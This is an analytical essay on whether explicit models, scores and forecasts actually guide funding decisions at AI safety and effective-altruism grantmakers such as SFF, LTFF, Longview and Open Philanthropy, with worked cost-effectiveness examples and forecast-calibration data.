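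SFF has also added some averaging. In the round described by the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), six recommenders considered applications in a main track, while two groups of three paid special attention to freedom and fairness. A "Synthetic Mean Recommender" then directed a further $3.58 million using an average of everyone's values, weighted so that each person had equal influence. The amounts that each source recommended for five organisations show how differently the money could arrive:

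| Organisation | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
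| AI & Democracy Foundation | $0 | $0 | $195,000 | $0 | $195,000 |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk of human extinction from AI, got 97% of its recommended funding from one track. FAR AI, a research organisation, got most of its money from the average. A recommender who gave an organisation zero might still admire it, but think that other recommenders' turns had already given it as much as it could use.

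### How much the funder decides

As the funder, Jaan Tallinn also assigns values to the recommenders, stating how much he wants to defer to each one and how that changes as that person directs more money. In 2025 the three recommenders on the freedom track directed $13.99 million, or about $4.7 million each, which was more than three times the top of the range SFF had estimated beforehand. The three on the fairness track directed $1.8 million, or $0.6 million each, which was below the bottom of their range. The announcement doesn't break down the reasons, but Tallinn's views of the recommenders presumably account for much of the gap. An applicant's prospects could depend on those views as much as on anything in the application.

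Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and helped to build the S-process, explained to Chen in 2026 why the funder decides last. A recommender might rank a good organisation low because she expects someone else to pay for it, which frees her own money for other things. A funder who can read everyone's reasoning before committing can spot this and give her less to direct. He can also simulate which grants an extra million dollars would produce. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), SFF used this feature to help other donors by publishing recommendations for money beyond what Tallinn had provided.

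In 2025, organisations could choose to take some of their money as a matching pledge, which they would receive only if other donors gave too. The formula raised the evaluations of organisations that did this, to reflect the outside money they would have to attract. This adjustment is a fully explicit model, and it probably guided some grants, since the same inputs from recommenders would have produced different amounts without it.

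Tallinn can adjust the final amounts and make grants that the S-process didn't recommend. In the second half of 2023, the process arrived at $223,000 for a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Tallinn had already decided, independently of the process, to give it $1 million.

SFF also makes early awards called speculation grants, which can pre-empt the algorithm. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was awarded about $434,000 in speculation grants, and the S-process later recommended $289,000 for it. Shapira (2026), a recommender in the 2026 round, writes that about 40 people can each award something like $250,000 in speculation grants, and a dozen recommenders then each direct $3 million to $4 million. He expected most of the S-process money to arrive late in the year. People who pick good projects get larger budgets in later rounds, which gives them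 a reason to judge carefully, but someone still has to decide which projects were good.

Eligibility rules can matter more than any of the curves. Habryka told Chen that SFF had blocked speculation grants to advocacy organisations in the latest round, affecting about 25 of them and delaying $3 million to $10 million. He was planning a rival platform at the time, so he isn't a neutral source, and the sum is his guess. But if his account is right, those organisations couldn't have got the early money however highly recommenders rated them.

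### Recommenders under time pressure

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who was an SFF recommender in 2021, 2024 and 2025, put in well over the required hours in the two later rounds and still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, he calls the process "highly time constrained" and says relying heavily on heuristics was inevitable (Mowshowitz, 2025). Habryka thinks SFF makes this worse by wanting every recommender to read every application, including those on subjects they know nothing about. He would let recommenders specialise.

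One heuristic Mowshowitz used in 2025 was to give low priority to all talent development and all "meta" work, meaning projects that support other projects. He saw plenty of direct work to fund and expected other recommenders to favour these categories. That may have been a sensible division of labour, but it means a low number from him may reflect a decision about the whole category, made before he looked at a particular training programme, and a guess about what other recommenders would do, rather than a low opinion of the programme.

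The 2021 recommenders allocated $9.6 million after four long meetings, several smaller discussions and many hours of reading. They spent more time on judgments that could plausibly change an allocation than on the rest. This is a reasonable use of limited time and resembles the LTFF's practice of scoring carefully only near the threshold, but it means the numbers in the system vary a lot in quality. The algorithm treats two first-dollar values of 0.6 identically, even if one followed a week of interviews and the other a quick reading of an application form.

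### Longview's predictions

According to Longview's *Grantmaking*, the staff begin with a long list of projects from their own research and their network of experts, and pick out the most promising to investigate. In the first stage of an investigation, they ask what the grant's largest effects would be, what would happen without it, how capable the key people are, how to think about its cost-effectiveness, and why it might fail. In the second stage, they settle the open questions and the budget, and ask what concrete predictions they would make about the grant's effects. If at least two team members then regard the opportunity as exceptional, Longview recommends it to the donors it advises.

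The recommendation includes the best case against the grant and quantitative predictions of the main outcomes, so that donors can see how likely Longview thinks each outcome is. Staff consider predictions before they decide, so the predictions could guide a recommendation. An investigator who finds she can't give a project more than a 20% chance of reaching its main goal may stop thinking of it as exceptional. But Longview states no probability below which it must reject a grant, and because it practises hits-based giving, 20% could be enough.

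Longview also says it checks on grantees regularly, compares their progress with its expectations, asks whether it would make the grant again, and investigates afresh before renewing. In describing this process, Longview doesn't say how often its predictions have come true. Its Emerging Challenges Fund pooled $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, and Longview describes the fund's annual report for that year as a top-level overview of the fund and its grants.

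A record of how accurate Longview's forecasts are would be simple to compile. If Longview had given 50 outcomes a 70% chance, about 35 should have happened. If only 20 had, donors should discount its forecasts, and staff would have a reason to lower them. Without such a record, donors can see how confident an investigator was but can't tell whether that confidence was justified.

Habryka complained to Chen that Longview has to choose grants that look credible to its donors, and that this rules out much of the most valuable work. If he is right, Longview makes its most important decision before anyone writes a forecast, and even perfectly accurate forecasts about the remaining grants wouldn't reveal it.

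### What a score can prove

Numbers determine grants at the LTFF and SFF. Anyone with the scores and the threshold could work out which LTFF applications passed, and anyone with all the S-process inputs could reproduce the SFF's grant amounts before the funder's final adjustments. Changing the inputs would change the result. By that standard, the numbers guide these decisions far more reliably than a back-of-the-envelope calculation does at Coefficient.

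Averaging managers' scores doesn't show whether an explicit model guided them, because the average is calculated the same way however the managers chose their scores. Suppose two LTFF managers each give an application 3.2. One estimated how many researchers the project would train and what each would cost, and would have given it 2.0 if the cost had come out twice as high. The other liked the applicant and wrote down a number that would pass. Both scores count equally in the average, although a calculation guided only the first.

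SFF comes closer than the LTFF to having the records needed to tell such cases apart. Its recommenders submit initial values and revise them after discussion, and each can publish both versions. If a recommender had raised the value of Y's first dollar from 0.6 to 0.8 between meetings, the two versions would show when about $19,000 moved from X to Y, but not whether she had found a calculation error, heard a persuasive argument, or noticed that Y was getting less than she wanted.

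## What published grant write-ups contain

Funders keep private most of the records that would show how a model was used in a decision, such as an investigator's spreadsheet or first guess at an input. Outsiders mainly have grant write-ups, which are published accounts of a grant and the reasons for it. These range from two sentences to thousands of words, but even the long ones contain very little calculation.

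### Eight write-ups compared

Open Philanthropy published write-ups for several grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2016, it explained a first grant of $500,000. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* describes a renewal, and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) describes a supplement. The table also includes two other Open Philanthropy grants, one described in *OpenAI General Support* (2017) and the other in *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017). AI Impacts is a small group that studies strategic questions about AI.

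The last three come from the LTFF. Its *April 2019* (2019) covers grants to Metaculus, a forecasting website, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Its *August 2019* (2019) covers a grant to HIPE, which helps British civil servants with their careers.

| Grant | Cost-effectiveness figure | Probability of success | Rejected alternative | Reservations | Forecasts one could check |
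|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2016, $500,000 | No | No | $1.5M a year for two years | Extensive | "Strong chance" of renewal next year |
| AI Impacts, 2016, $32,000 | No | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, 2017, $30M | No | In words: a fairly small chance of very large impact | Only in general terms: funding particular lines of research | Brief: a past disagreement, perhaps more to come | No, only questions for later review |
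| MIRI, 2017, $3.75M | No | In words: a "nontrivial chance" of extreme value | No | Advisers still sceptical on balance | No |
| MIRI, 2019, $2.65M | No | No | No | By reference to earlier pages | No |
| Metaculus, 2019, $70,000 | No | No | The full $150,000 requested | No full-time leader; a stronger competitor | Will struggle without a dedicated leader; no date |
| CFAR, 2019, $150,000 | No | No | No grant, with likely layoffs | Founders gone; staff less keen on the main workshops | Will struggle to keep up its quality; no date |
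| HIPE, 2019, $60,000 | No | No | No | No robust way of tracking impact | No |

When any of the eight write-ups mentions a rejected alternative, that alternative is a different grant amount for the same group. None describes another applicant who was turned down.

Open Philanthropy put a lot of work into its 2016 decision on a grant to MIRI without producing an estimate. Technical advisers and outside academics reviewed a selection of MIRI's recent results, a programme officer spent about 100 hours on its research agenda, and staff and advisers then met for a day. They tentatively concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research they might fund. They likened the output they had reviewed to one to three years' work by an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015, and Open Philanthropy could have compared that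 with the cost of similar work elsewhere, although the reviewed results were only part of MIRI's output. Instead, it wrote that one could argue for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and that it chose the figure that would best signal its attitude to MIRI.

The stated reason is fairly good evidence of how the funder set the amount, because a funder that wanted to look rigorous is unlikely to have invented it. If anyone did make a back-of-the-envelope calculation, it apparently didn't determine the size of the grant.

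The 2017 renewal came to $1.25 million a year, close to the sum Open Philanthropy had just rejected. Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for the change. An outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. The review probably guided the decision, in that a poor one would have left MIRI with less money. A write-up can therefore identify what changed a funder's mind, in this case one expert's opinion.

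Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was 60 times the size of its first grant to MIRI. Open Philanthropy said its full thinking on the size would be "prohibitively difficult to communicate", but it outlined an argument that resembles an expected-value calculation. It argued that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, that OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if it did, and that a partnership, with Holden Karnofsky joining OpenAI's board, might improve OpenAI's approach to safety. Open Philanthropy could have put a number on each step. The partnership's effect on safety mattered most, since Open Philanthropy said the case depended on the partnership, but it is also the hardest step to estimate.

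The same page discloses that two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties are a reason to examine the inputs to the decision closely, though they don't show that anyone judged the grant badly. The page gives no numerical inputs.

Oliver Habryka, then one of the LTFF's managers, came closer to a written model when he recommended $28,000 for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction that teaches scientific reasoning. About 650 participants in mathematics olympiads would receive it, at roughly $43 each. He divided the likely impact into three questions: how the book affects readers, whether olympiad participants are a good audience, and whether the team could carry out the plan. A guess that one recipient in 650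 would go on to work on catastrophic risk would have given a cost of $28,000 per recruit, which the fund could have compared with other ways of recruiting people. Habryka answered all three questions in prose. (In the end, a private donor paid for the books.)

### How much funders publish

Open Philanthropy wrote less about its grants to MIRI as the grants grew. It published over 3,000 words about the first $500,000, around 400 about the $3.75 million renewal, and just over 100 about the 2019 supplement. The later write-ups were shorter partly because they could refer back to the earlier ones. There was also less to explain about the 2019 grant, because a committee had set the amount by aggregating its members' judgments.

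However, short pages existed from the start. Open Philanthropy published its two sentences on AI Impacts in February 2017, a month before the long OpenAI page. It wrote at length about MIRI because the work was hard to assess and donors would want a frank opinion, and about OpenAI because the grant was large and unusually structured. Even for a grant of just $100,000, its *Future of Life Institute General Support* sets out a rationale and reservations. The long pages are therefore a poor sample of its grants, because they overrepresent cases that staff found difficult or expected to be controversial, where a simple calculation was least likely to be decisive.

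In *Our process for publishing grant pages*, Open Philanthropy said it published almost all its grants because it valued openness. It withheld some to protect grantees from hostile governments, to respect their privacy, or to avoid helping their political opponents prepare. From 2023, it left most individual recipients' names off grant pages. It also put some similar grants on a single page, so readers learn less about each one.

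In 2019, the length of an LTFF write-up depended on how much time the fund manager had. Some grants got two or three sentences, while Habryka wrote more than 1,000 words on others. He thought that funders in effective altruism gave too little feedback, usually because they were short of time, and he wanted applicants to understand how he made decisions. One reader who admired his write-ups warned that having to defend each one against critics, some of them rude, would discourage Habryka from writing more.

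The fictional grants the fund was using by 2023 spare real applicants public criticism and can show a borderline case more clearly than a list of successes can. But nobody can check three years later whether a fictional grantee did what the fund expected.

### Why write-ups are weak evidence

Funders publish write-ups after they have chosen the grants, and the author may not be the person who made the choice. Someone other than the grant investigator wrote the OpenAI page and the 2016 MIRI page, and the investigator only reviewed them. The grantees' staff also reviewed them, which could lead an author to soften criticism, although the MIRI page still contains plenty of harsh criticism.

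Habryka wrote that for some of his grants there were "more publicly defensible" arguments than the ones he gave, but that he had tried to explain "the actual models that drove my decisions". By models he meant his own understanding of how a field works, not spreadsheets. His remark implies that a grantmaker can make a grant for one set of reasons and explain it with a more presentable set, and readers of a less candid write-up can't tell which set they have been given.

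The most useful statements are about what would have changed the decision. Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on impact measures, which are ways to stop an AI system from causing large side effects. He doubted that this research would make much progress on the central problems, and wrote that he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large, without endorsements from researchers he trusted. He could be wrong about his own motives, but this is the kind of claim needed to meet the definition of "guides". None of the April 2019 write-ups includes a statement that the decision would have been different without a calculation.

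Grantmakers may still have made calculations that they didn't publish. Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* dates the organisation's first experiments with numerical forecasts to early 2016, so the "strong chance" that it would renew MIRI's grant may well have been recorded internally as a percentage. The LTFF's managers voted independently on the April 2019 applications, but the write-ups don't include their votes.

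Published numbers can also mislead. In August 2019 Habryka estimated, very roughly, that the latest round was about 25% less cost-effective than the one before. The fund had already chosen the grants, and he didn't show how he reached the figure, so it is hard to see how it could have guided the choices. He also warned that readers who added up his criticisms would get the wrong impression, because he had criticisms of almost every project and still thought very highly of the round.

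The lack of rejected proposals is probably the most serious gap. If a fund published estimates for 40 grants and all were above its bar, the fund might have refused everything below the bar, or investigators might equally have adjusted their inputs until the projects they liked passed. To tell which, a reader would need at least the estimates for proposals the fund turned down.

### How accurate investigators' forecasts were

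*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) checks the forecasts that Open Philanthropy's investigators recorded in internal grant write-ups across its causes. These write-ups have an optional table where investigators can state a prediction, a probability and a date. One investigator gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by January 2018. Another gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant.

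By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 forecasts, usually three to eight per write-up. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and staff had marked 743 as true or false. Most of the other 602 were overdue, often because investigators score forecasts only when a grant comes up for renewal. Staff had left the rest unassessed for reasons such as vague wording or the time needed to check them.

| Stated probability | Forecasts scored | Share that came true |
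|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

The investigators were reasonably well calibrated. Events happened about as often as they had forecast, except when they were nearly certain, and the table has only eight such cases. They may have been a little more overconfident than the table suggests, because a forecast of exactly 80% falls in the 70–80% row. If investigators favoured round numbers, many forecasts in that row were at its upper end. Prieto later pooled the forecasts above and below 50% and found weak evidence of overconfidence.

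Someone who gave every grantee a 50% chance of reaching its milestone would be perfectly calibrated if half of them did, but would be no help in choosing between them. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well forecasts distinguish the grantees that succeed from those that don't. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% gives 0.25.

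The investigators averaged 0.217, slightly better than that. The score equals miscalibration minus resolution plus b(1 − b), where b is the share of events that happened and resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Since b was 51%, the last term was about 0.25. Resolution was 0.037, which leaves roughly 0.004 for miscalibration. So the investigators had a good sense of how uncertain they were, but they were not very good at telling which predictions would come true. Staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes, and Prieto wasn't sure that taking longer would be worthwhile.

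These results could be biased, because the investigator who made a forecast usually also scored it. She could have chosen easy questions or given herself the benefit of the doubt, perhaps without realising it. The scored forecasts weren't a random sample. They also covered everything from vaccine trials to cage-free eggs, so AI safety grantmakers could be more or less accurate than average. GiveWell checked the forecasts attached to its own grants and found them slightly too optimistic.

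The forecasts' accuracy is little guide to their influence, because a superior could ignore a perfect forecast or base a renewal on a terrible one. Prieto said he would have to defer to the decision-makers on this, but he thought they treated predictions as "just one piece of evidence". The low resolution is a reason to think that the forecasts deserved only modest weight, but it doesn't prove that decision-makers gave them only that much. Open Philanthropy logs forecasts only after it approves a grant, so the database can't be used to check whether proposals with worse forecasts were less likely to get money.

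The results are some evidence against the suspicion that investigators inflate their numbers to win approval. If they did so routinely, grantees should have missed their milestones far more often than the forecasts implied. But the forecasts cover outcomes that investigators feared as well as ones they hoped for, and milestones are comparatively easy to check. In the imagined case, the investigator's guess of 100 microdooms could be ten times too high even if her milestone forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

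## The view that explicit models guide funding

A funder can calculate without publishing the results, so the lack of arithmetic in grant write-ups doesn't show whether models affect funding. The best evidence that they do comes from the part of Coefficient Giving that works on global health and other present-day problems. Staff there make a numerical estimate of the value of every large grant, and in 2021 the organisation gave up a programme after the estimates became unfavourable. There is less evidence for AI safety, and the strongest of it is about choosing the cause rather than choosing individual grants.

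### Calculating returns in global health

Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, gives the basic formula:

social return = benefits per year × years of benefits × chance of success ÷ cost

Staff measure benefits in "Open Phil dollars", each worth as much as one extra dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. They assume that doubling a person's income does the same good at any starting income, and they value a year of doubled income at $50,000 × ln 2, or about $35,000. They value a year of healthy life at three times as much, hence the $100,000 figure given earlier. That value is uncertain, because most studies of what people would pay for another year of life find amounts between six months' and ten years' income. The uncertainty matters less when staff compare two health grants, because a lower value would reduce both returns in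 proportion.

Hickman writes that staff generally try to keep the result for every grant above the bar of slightly over 2,000. According to Open Philanthropy's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025), they often build several versions of a BOTEC with optimistic and pessimistic inputs, partly to find out what would have to be true for the grant to reach the bar. But they settle on a single best guess for each large grant so that they can compare programmes. Besides the BOTEC, staff weigh the grantee's leadership and track record, and benefits that are hard to model.

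One of the published examples is a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug, as an addition to standard tuberculosis treatment. Staff estimated that 5.5 million people would be on treatment when the final trial finished, and that 60% of them would add the drug if it worked. About 6% of treated patients die. Cutting that by a tenth would prevent roughly 19,900 deaths a year, each of which costs 27 years of healthy life. At $100,000 per healthy year, the benefit comes to about $54 billion for each year that the drug is in use. Staff assumed that the grant would bring it into use one year sooner. They put the cost of the whole programme at $7 million and the chance of success at 40%:

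$54 billion ÷ $7 million × 0.40 ≈ 3,000

The trial would cost $320,000. Open Philanthropy divided by the full $7 million because a funder that pays for a small share of a programme should claim only that share of the benefits. Dividing by $320,000 would have given a return of more than 67,000.

The grant would have fallen below the bar if the chance of success had been under about 26%, since 2,000 × $7 million ÷ $54 billion = 0.26. The same arithmetic gives a break-even point for each of the other main inputs, holding the rest fixed:

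| Input | Staff's figure | Figure at which the return drops to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 40% | 26% |
| Years by which the grant speeds up adoption | 1 | 0.65 (about 8 months) |
| Relative cut in deaths | 10% | 6.5% |
| Share of patients who add the drug | 60% | 39% |
| Cost of the whole programme | $7 million | $10.8 million |

The 60% uptake figure is questionable because staff acknowledged that it was higher than they assume for most drugs. The grant would still be above the bar with either 50% uptake or a 30% chance of success, but with both, the return would be about 1,900, which is below the bar.

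More than a year after making the grant, staff thought 30% would have been a better estimate of the chance of success. They also thought the grant had probably sped up adoption by three years rather than one, and that widespread use was 18 years away rather than eight. On balance, they concluded that the return should have been higher. If tuberculosis cases fall by 2% a year, as they had assumed, the three changes together give a return of about 5,700.

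In another example, a grant to develop a faster way of detecting lead in paint had an estimated return of about 6,500. Staff checked that the return would stay above the bar if any one input moved to the pessimistic end of its range, but it could still fall below the bar if two inputs were worse than expected. If half as many countries adopted the method and the developers deserved half as much of the credit, both of which staff considered plausible, the return would be about 1,600.

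The results of these calculations were close enough to the funding bar that they could have guided a decision. The examples don't prove that they did, because Open Philanthropy drew them all from grants it had made. Better evidence would be a case in which a funder moved money elsewhere because of a poor result.

### Leaving criminal justice reform

Open Philanthropy hired Chloe Cockburn in 2015 to lead its work on reducing imprisonment in the United States. At the time, a grant to benefit Americans had to do at least 100 times as much good as giving the same money to an average American. Open Philanthropy based this bar on a comparison with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people. The average American's income was about 100 times that of GiveDirectly's recipients, so Open Philanthropy assumed that a dollar did about 100 times as much good for the recipients. The criminal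 justice programme valued a year of prison averted at $50,000, according to *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (Sempere, 2022). A $1 million grant therefore had to avert at least 2,000 years of imprisonment, before any discounts for uncertainty and shared credit.

The bar rose because GiveWell found better charities. By the end of 2018, it recommended several that it thought were 5 to 15 times as cost-effective as giving cash, and they could use about $290 million more. In 2019, Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* concluded that the relevant bar was probably closer to 1,000. At that level, the $1 million grant would have to avert 20,000 years of imprisonment.

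Staff then looked at 33 large grants in American policy and scientific research, worth $73 million, for which the investigator had made a BOTEC beforehand. All 33 had an estimated return of at least 100, but only eight reached 1,000, and one grant to a malaria project accounted for more than half of the money in those eight. The post warned that programme officers generally made these calculations for grants they already wanted to recommend and were probably too generous. That is a reason to distrust any single figure, but it makes the overall result more convincing, because most of the grants missed the new bar even on generous estimates.

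Cockburn said in a 2020 interview, which Sempere quotes, that criminal justice reform had an estimated return of around 250, compared with roughly 1,000 for GiveWell's charities. The programme had comfortably cleared the old bar but was now far below the new one. She believed the true figure was closer to 1,000 than she had been able to show, partly because avoiding a year in jail might be worth $250,000 rather than the $100,000 in the formula. Even if all the programme's benefits had come from reducing time in jail, the higher value would have raised its return only to about 625.

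In November 2021 Open Philanthropy turned the programme into an independent organisation, Just Impact, under Cockburn. Robinson and Berger (2021), in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, wrote that GiveWell's charities offered higher cost-effectiveness than programmes for citizens of wealthy countries, and that future grants would therefore shift towards helping people abroad. The programme had given more than $130 million over six years, and Just Impact would get about $50 million over the next three and a half. (The larger total of $250 million in a press report, *With More Donors on Board* (2021), includes grants on which the team had only advised. Five other donors committed a further $39 million to the new organisation.)

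Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, doesn't dispute that the programme was less cost-effective than the alternatives. In his own rough model, systemic reform costs about $8,200 per year of healthy life, compared with about $245 for anti-malaria nets. He complains that Open Philanthropy acted too slowly. By his count, it gave about $200 million from 2013 to 2021, including the parting grant, about half of it after the 2019 comparison. Grants to the field rose in the months after the post, with $10 million for one group and $7.8 million for another, although several of Open Philanthropy's other programmes also grew that year.

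He suggests that the delay may be explained by inertia, the awkwardness of ending a bet on a particular person, and a wish not to leave grantees stranded. He is also unsure why Open Philanthropy chose the field. Staff told him that the most accurate explanations were early calculations, the value of learning, and the chance to influence how other money was spent. Some outsiders he consulted, mostly longtermists, thought it more likely that the donors' progressive politics or a desire to look less strange had played a part.

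The exit is still a good example of a model guiding an allocation. In 2015 it seemed plausible that GiveWell would run out of charities better than cash. If it had, the bar would have stayed near 100, and a programme with a return of 250 would have been a strong candidate for more money. The other reasons Robinson and Berger offer, such as greater independence for the team and a better chance of attracting donors, explain why the programme became a separate organisation, but not why Open Philanthropy wanted to spend its own money elsewhere. Part of the delay was deliberate. The 2019 post had said that staff planned no rapid changes and would give key grantees at least another year of funding if they ever wound a programme down.

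The comparison had much less influence on how quickly Open Philanthropy left. Just Impact's first grant averaged about $14 million a year, compared with about $22 million a year under the old programme, so Open Philanthropy at first cut its support by roughly a third. At a return of 250, the $50 million exit grant would do as much good as $12.5 million given to GiveWell's charities.

This comparison was possible because the programme and GiveWell's charities both helped people alive today, which let staff express their results in the same unit, and because GiveWell supplied a benchmark that the programme's own staff didn't control. AI safety grantmakers have no equivalent of GiveWell's charities to compare their grants with.

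### Estimates for longtermist grants

Some staff say they do make such estimates for longtermist work. In an online discussion of whether effective altruists had moved away from cost-effectiveness analysis, an Open Philanthropy staff member who investigated AI grants replied that the organisation still did "lots of them internally". The staff member added that whenever they examined an AI-related project closely, they found it nearly as likely to do harm as good, so they funded almost entirely research and the training of new people. This is a specific claim that analysis changed what kind of AI work got funded, and it fits the AI governance team's published account of its strategy. But the staff member gave no example, and an analysis that reaches this conclusion may contain very few numbers.

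Ajeya Cotra made the best-known estimate. Cotra (2021) said in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session held early that year, that she was trying to work out how much the "last long-termist dollar" would reduce existential risk. The last dollar is the least valuable one a funder expects to spend after funding everything better. If Open Philanthropy gave all its money to longtermist causes, it would have to go far down its list of projects, and Cotra wanted to know whether those at the bottom would still be worth funding.

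She settled on research that would speed up the response to new pathogens, because it could absorb a great deal of money and its benefits seemed fairly robust. She estimated that it would cost about $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion to reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe by one in ten thousand. In the units used earlier, that is $200 million per microdoom. The imagined $2 million grant for AI tests was supposed to buy 5 microdooms at $400,000 each, so it looked 500 times as cost-effective.

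Both figures could be right despite a gap of that size, because Cotra meant hers as a conservative floor and believed that AI risk currently offered better value. Almost any AI safety proposal would clear a floor of $200 million per microdoom, so no investigator could use it as a bar. The estimate could only inform how money is divided between longtermist and other causes.

Whether Cotra's floor is more cost-effective than anti-malaria nets depends on how much weight one gives to future people. About 8 billion people are alive, so reducing the risk of extinction by one in ten thousand saves 800,000 of them in expectation. At Cotra's floor, that reduction costs $20 billion, or $25,000 per life. Sempere assumes that nets save a life for $3,000 to $10,000. Nets are therefore more cost-effective if only present lives count, but Cotra's floor is far more cost-effective if future lives count equally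 and there are enough of them.

It is unclear whether the estimate changed any budget. Cotra explained its purpose, but neither she nor Open Philanthropy has publicly tied a particular allocation to it. Karnofsky remarked that such estimates had never moved him away from more informal methods. This is compatible with the staff member's account, since an organisation can make many estimates and seldom put them above its own judgment.

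### The size of the future and the choice of cause

A calculation could also have influenced every AI safety grant, without appearing in any grant file, by persuading donors to fund the field at all. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra describes two reasonable ways to divide money between ethical outlooks. A funder can give each outlook a share that reflects how plausible it seems. Or it can estimate how much is at stake under each outlook, multiply that by its plausibility, and give everything to the one with the highest result. She says most sensible versions of the second method would favour the longtermist outlook.

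She adds a condition, which an example can illustrate. Suppose that $20 billion could either save 4 million lives through malaria nets, at $5,000 per life, or reduce the risk of extinction this century by one in ten thousand. Suppose also that 10 billion people will live in each future century.

- If every later century carries a 10% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to survive about nine more centuries after this one, with 90 billion people in them. The reduction in risk is worth 9 million future lives, about twice as many as the nets would save.
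- If humanity becomes secure after this century and lasts a million more, 10,000 trillion people will live. The reduction in risk is now worth a trillion lives, or 250,000 times as many as the nets.

In the first case, slightly different inputs could reverse the ranking. In the second, someone who gave the longtermist outlook only a 1% chance of being right would still find 2,500 times as much at stake in preventing extinction. Cotra says that a long future on Earth, with risks continuing much as they are now, might not be enough to make existential risk the top priority. The definition of "guides" requires this kind of statement, which identifies an input that would have changed the conclusion.

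The calculation doesn't help an investigator choose between grants. The number of future lives multiplies the value of every project that reduces the risk of extinction, so it cancels when she compares two AI safety teams, just as the value of a healthy year cancels when she compares two health grants. She still has to estimate each team's effect on the risk, for which she has the least evidence. Someone can therefore believe that funders used a model to choose the cause and also accept Karnofsky's testimony that they didn't use models to choose the grants.

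Forecasts may also have guided funding. Karnofsky judged in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and Cotra says this was an important part of the case for giving AI risk special attention. She says she later began her own report on AI timelines because the answer could affect budgets.

One objection is that Open Philanthropy chose AI safety on other grounds and that the arithmetic only made the choice look rigorous. Its own descriptions lend this some support. While already recommending grants on AI risk, Open Philanthropy described its way of comparing opportunities across focus areas as "very intuitive and heuristic". It listed how to compare small reductions in catastrophic risk with other kinds of grant as an open question and wanted research on it. It also did not allocate its funding solely by these calculations, and practised worldview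 diversification instead. Sempere has what he calls a weak impression that this policy began as an approximation to expected value and became a "peace pact" that discouraged comparisons between causes.

Cotra's account is also weaker evidence because she gave it in 2021, several years after the first AI grants, and people can sincerely remember an argument as more decisive than it was. A donor who feared that AI might kill everyone alive could have reached the same decision without counting future generations. If AI safety work were ten times as cost-effective as Cotra's floor, it would save present lives at $2,500 each, slightly less than Sempere's range for malaria nets.

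The objection applies more strongly to the size of the budget than to the choice of cause. In 2016 the harm from AI was hypothetical and almost no one was funding work to prevent it, so few people would have chosen AI safety by intuition alone. Those who chose it probably relied partly on a rough multiplication of a small probability by an enormous loss. But the product is so large that it would justify almost any budget, so something else must have determined the decision to give longtermist work a third or a half of the money rather than all of it.

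## The view that informed judgment should decide

Many AI safety grantmakers believe spreadsheets should have little influence on their decisions, and some say so openly. Open Philanthropy wrote that its grant decisions "rely crucially on our uncertain, subjective judgments". A funder that gives judgment as its reason isn't rationalizing, because it hasn't picked a calculation's inputs to get a particular result. It may still choose badly, but outsiders know what it relied on.

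Supporters of this view argue that AI safety grants produce important results rarely, late and in ways that are hard to observe. Nobody can therefore measure the inputs for a cost-effectiveness estimate, and small changes in guessed inputs reverse the ranking of two grants. An experienced grantmaker also knows things about people and projects that no model includes. Supporters conclude that she will choose better by judgment than by calculation, but this doesn't follow without some reason to think that her judgment is good.

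Even funders with much better data don't rely on calculation alone. GiveWell (2025) calls cost-effectiveness analysis the most important single input into its recommendations, but considers its numbers "extremely rough" and relies heavily on other factors too. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness*, which deals mostly with global health, says the organisation tests grants against its bar whenever possible but may skip the full analysis for grants that are very small or hard to model, which could include most of its AI safety grants.

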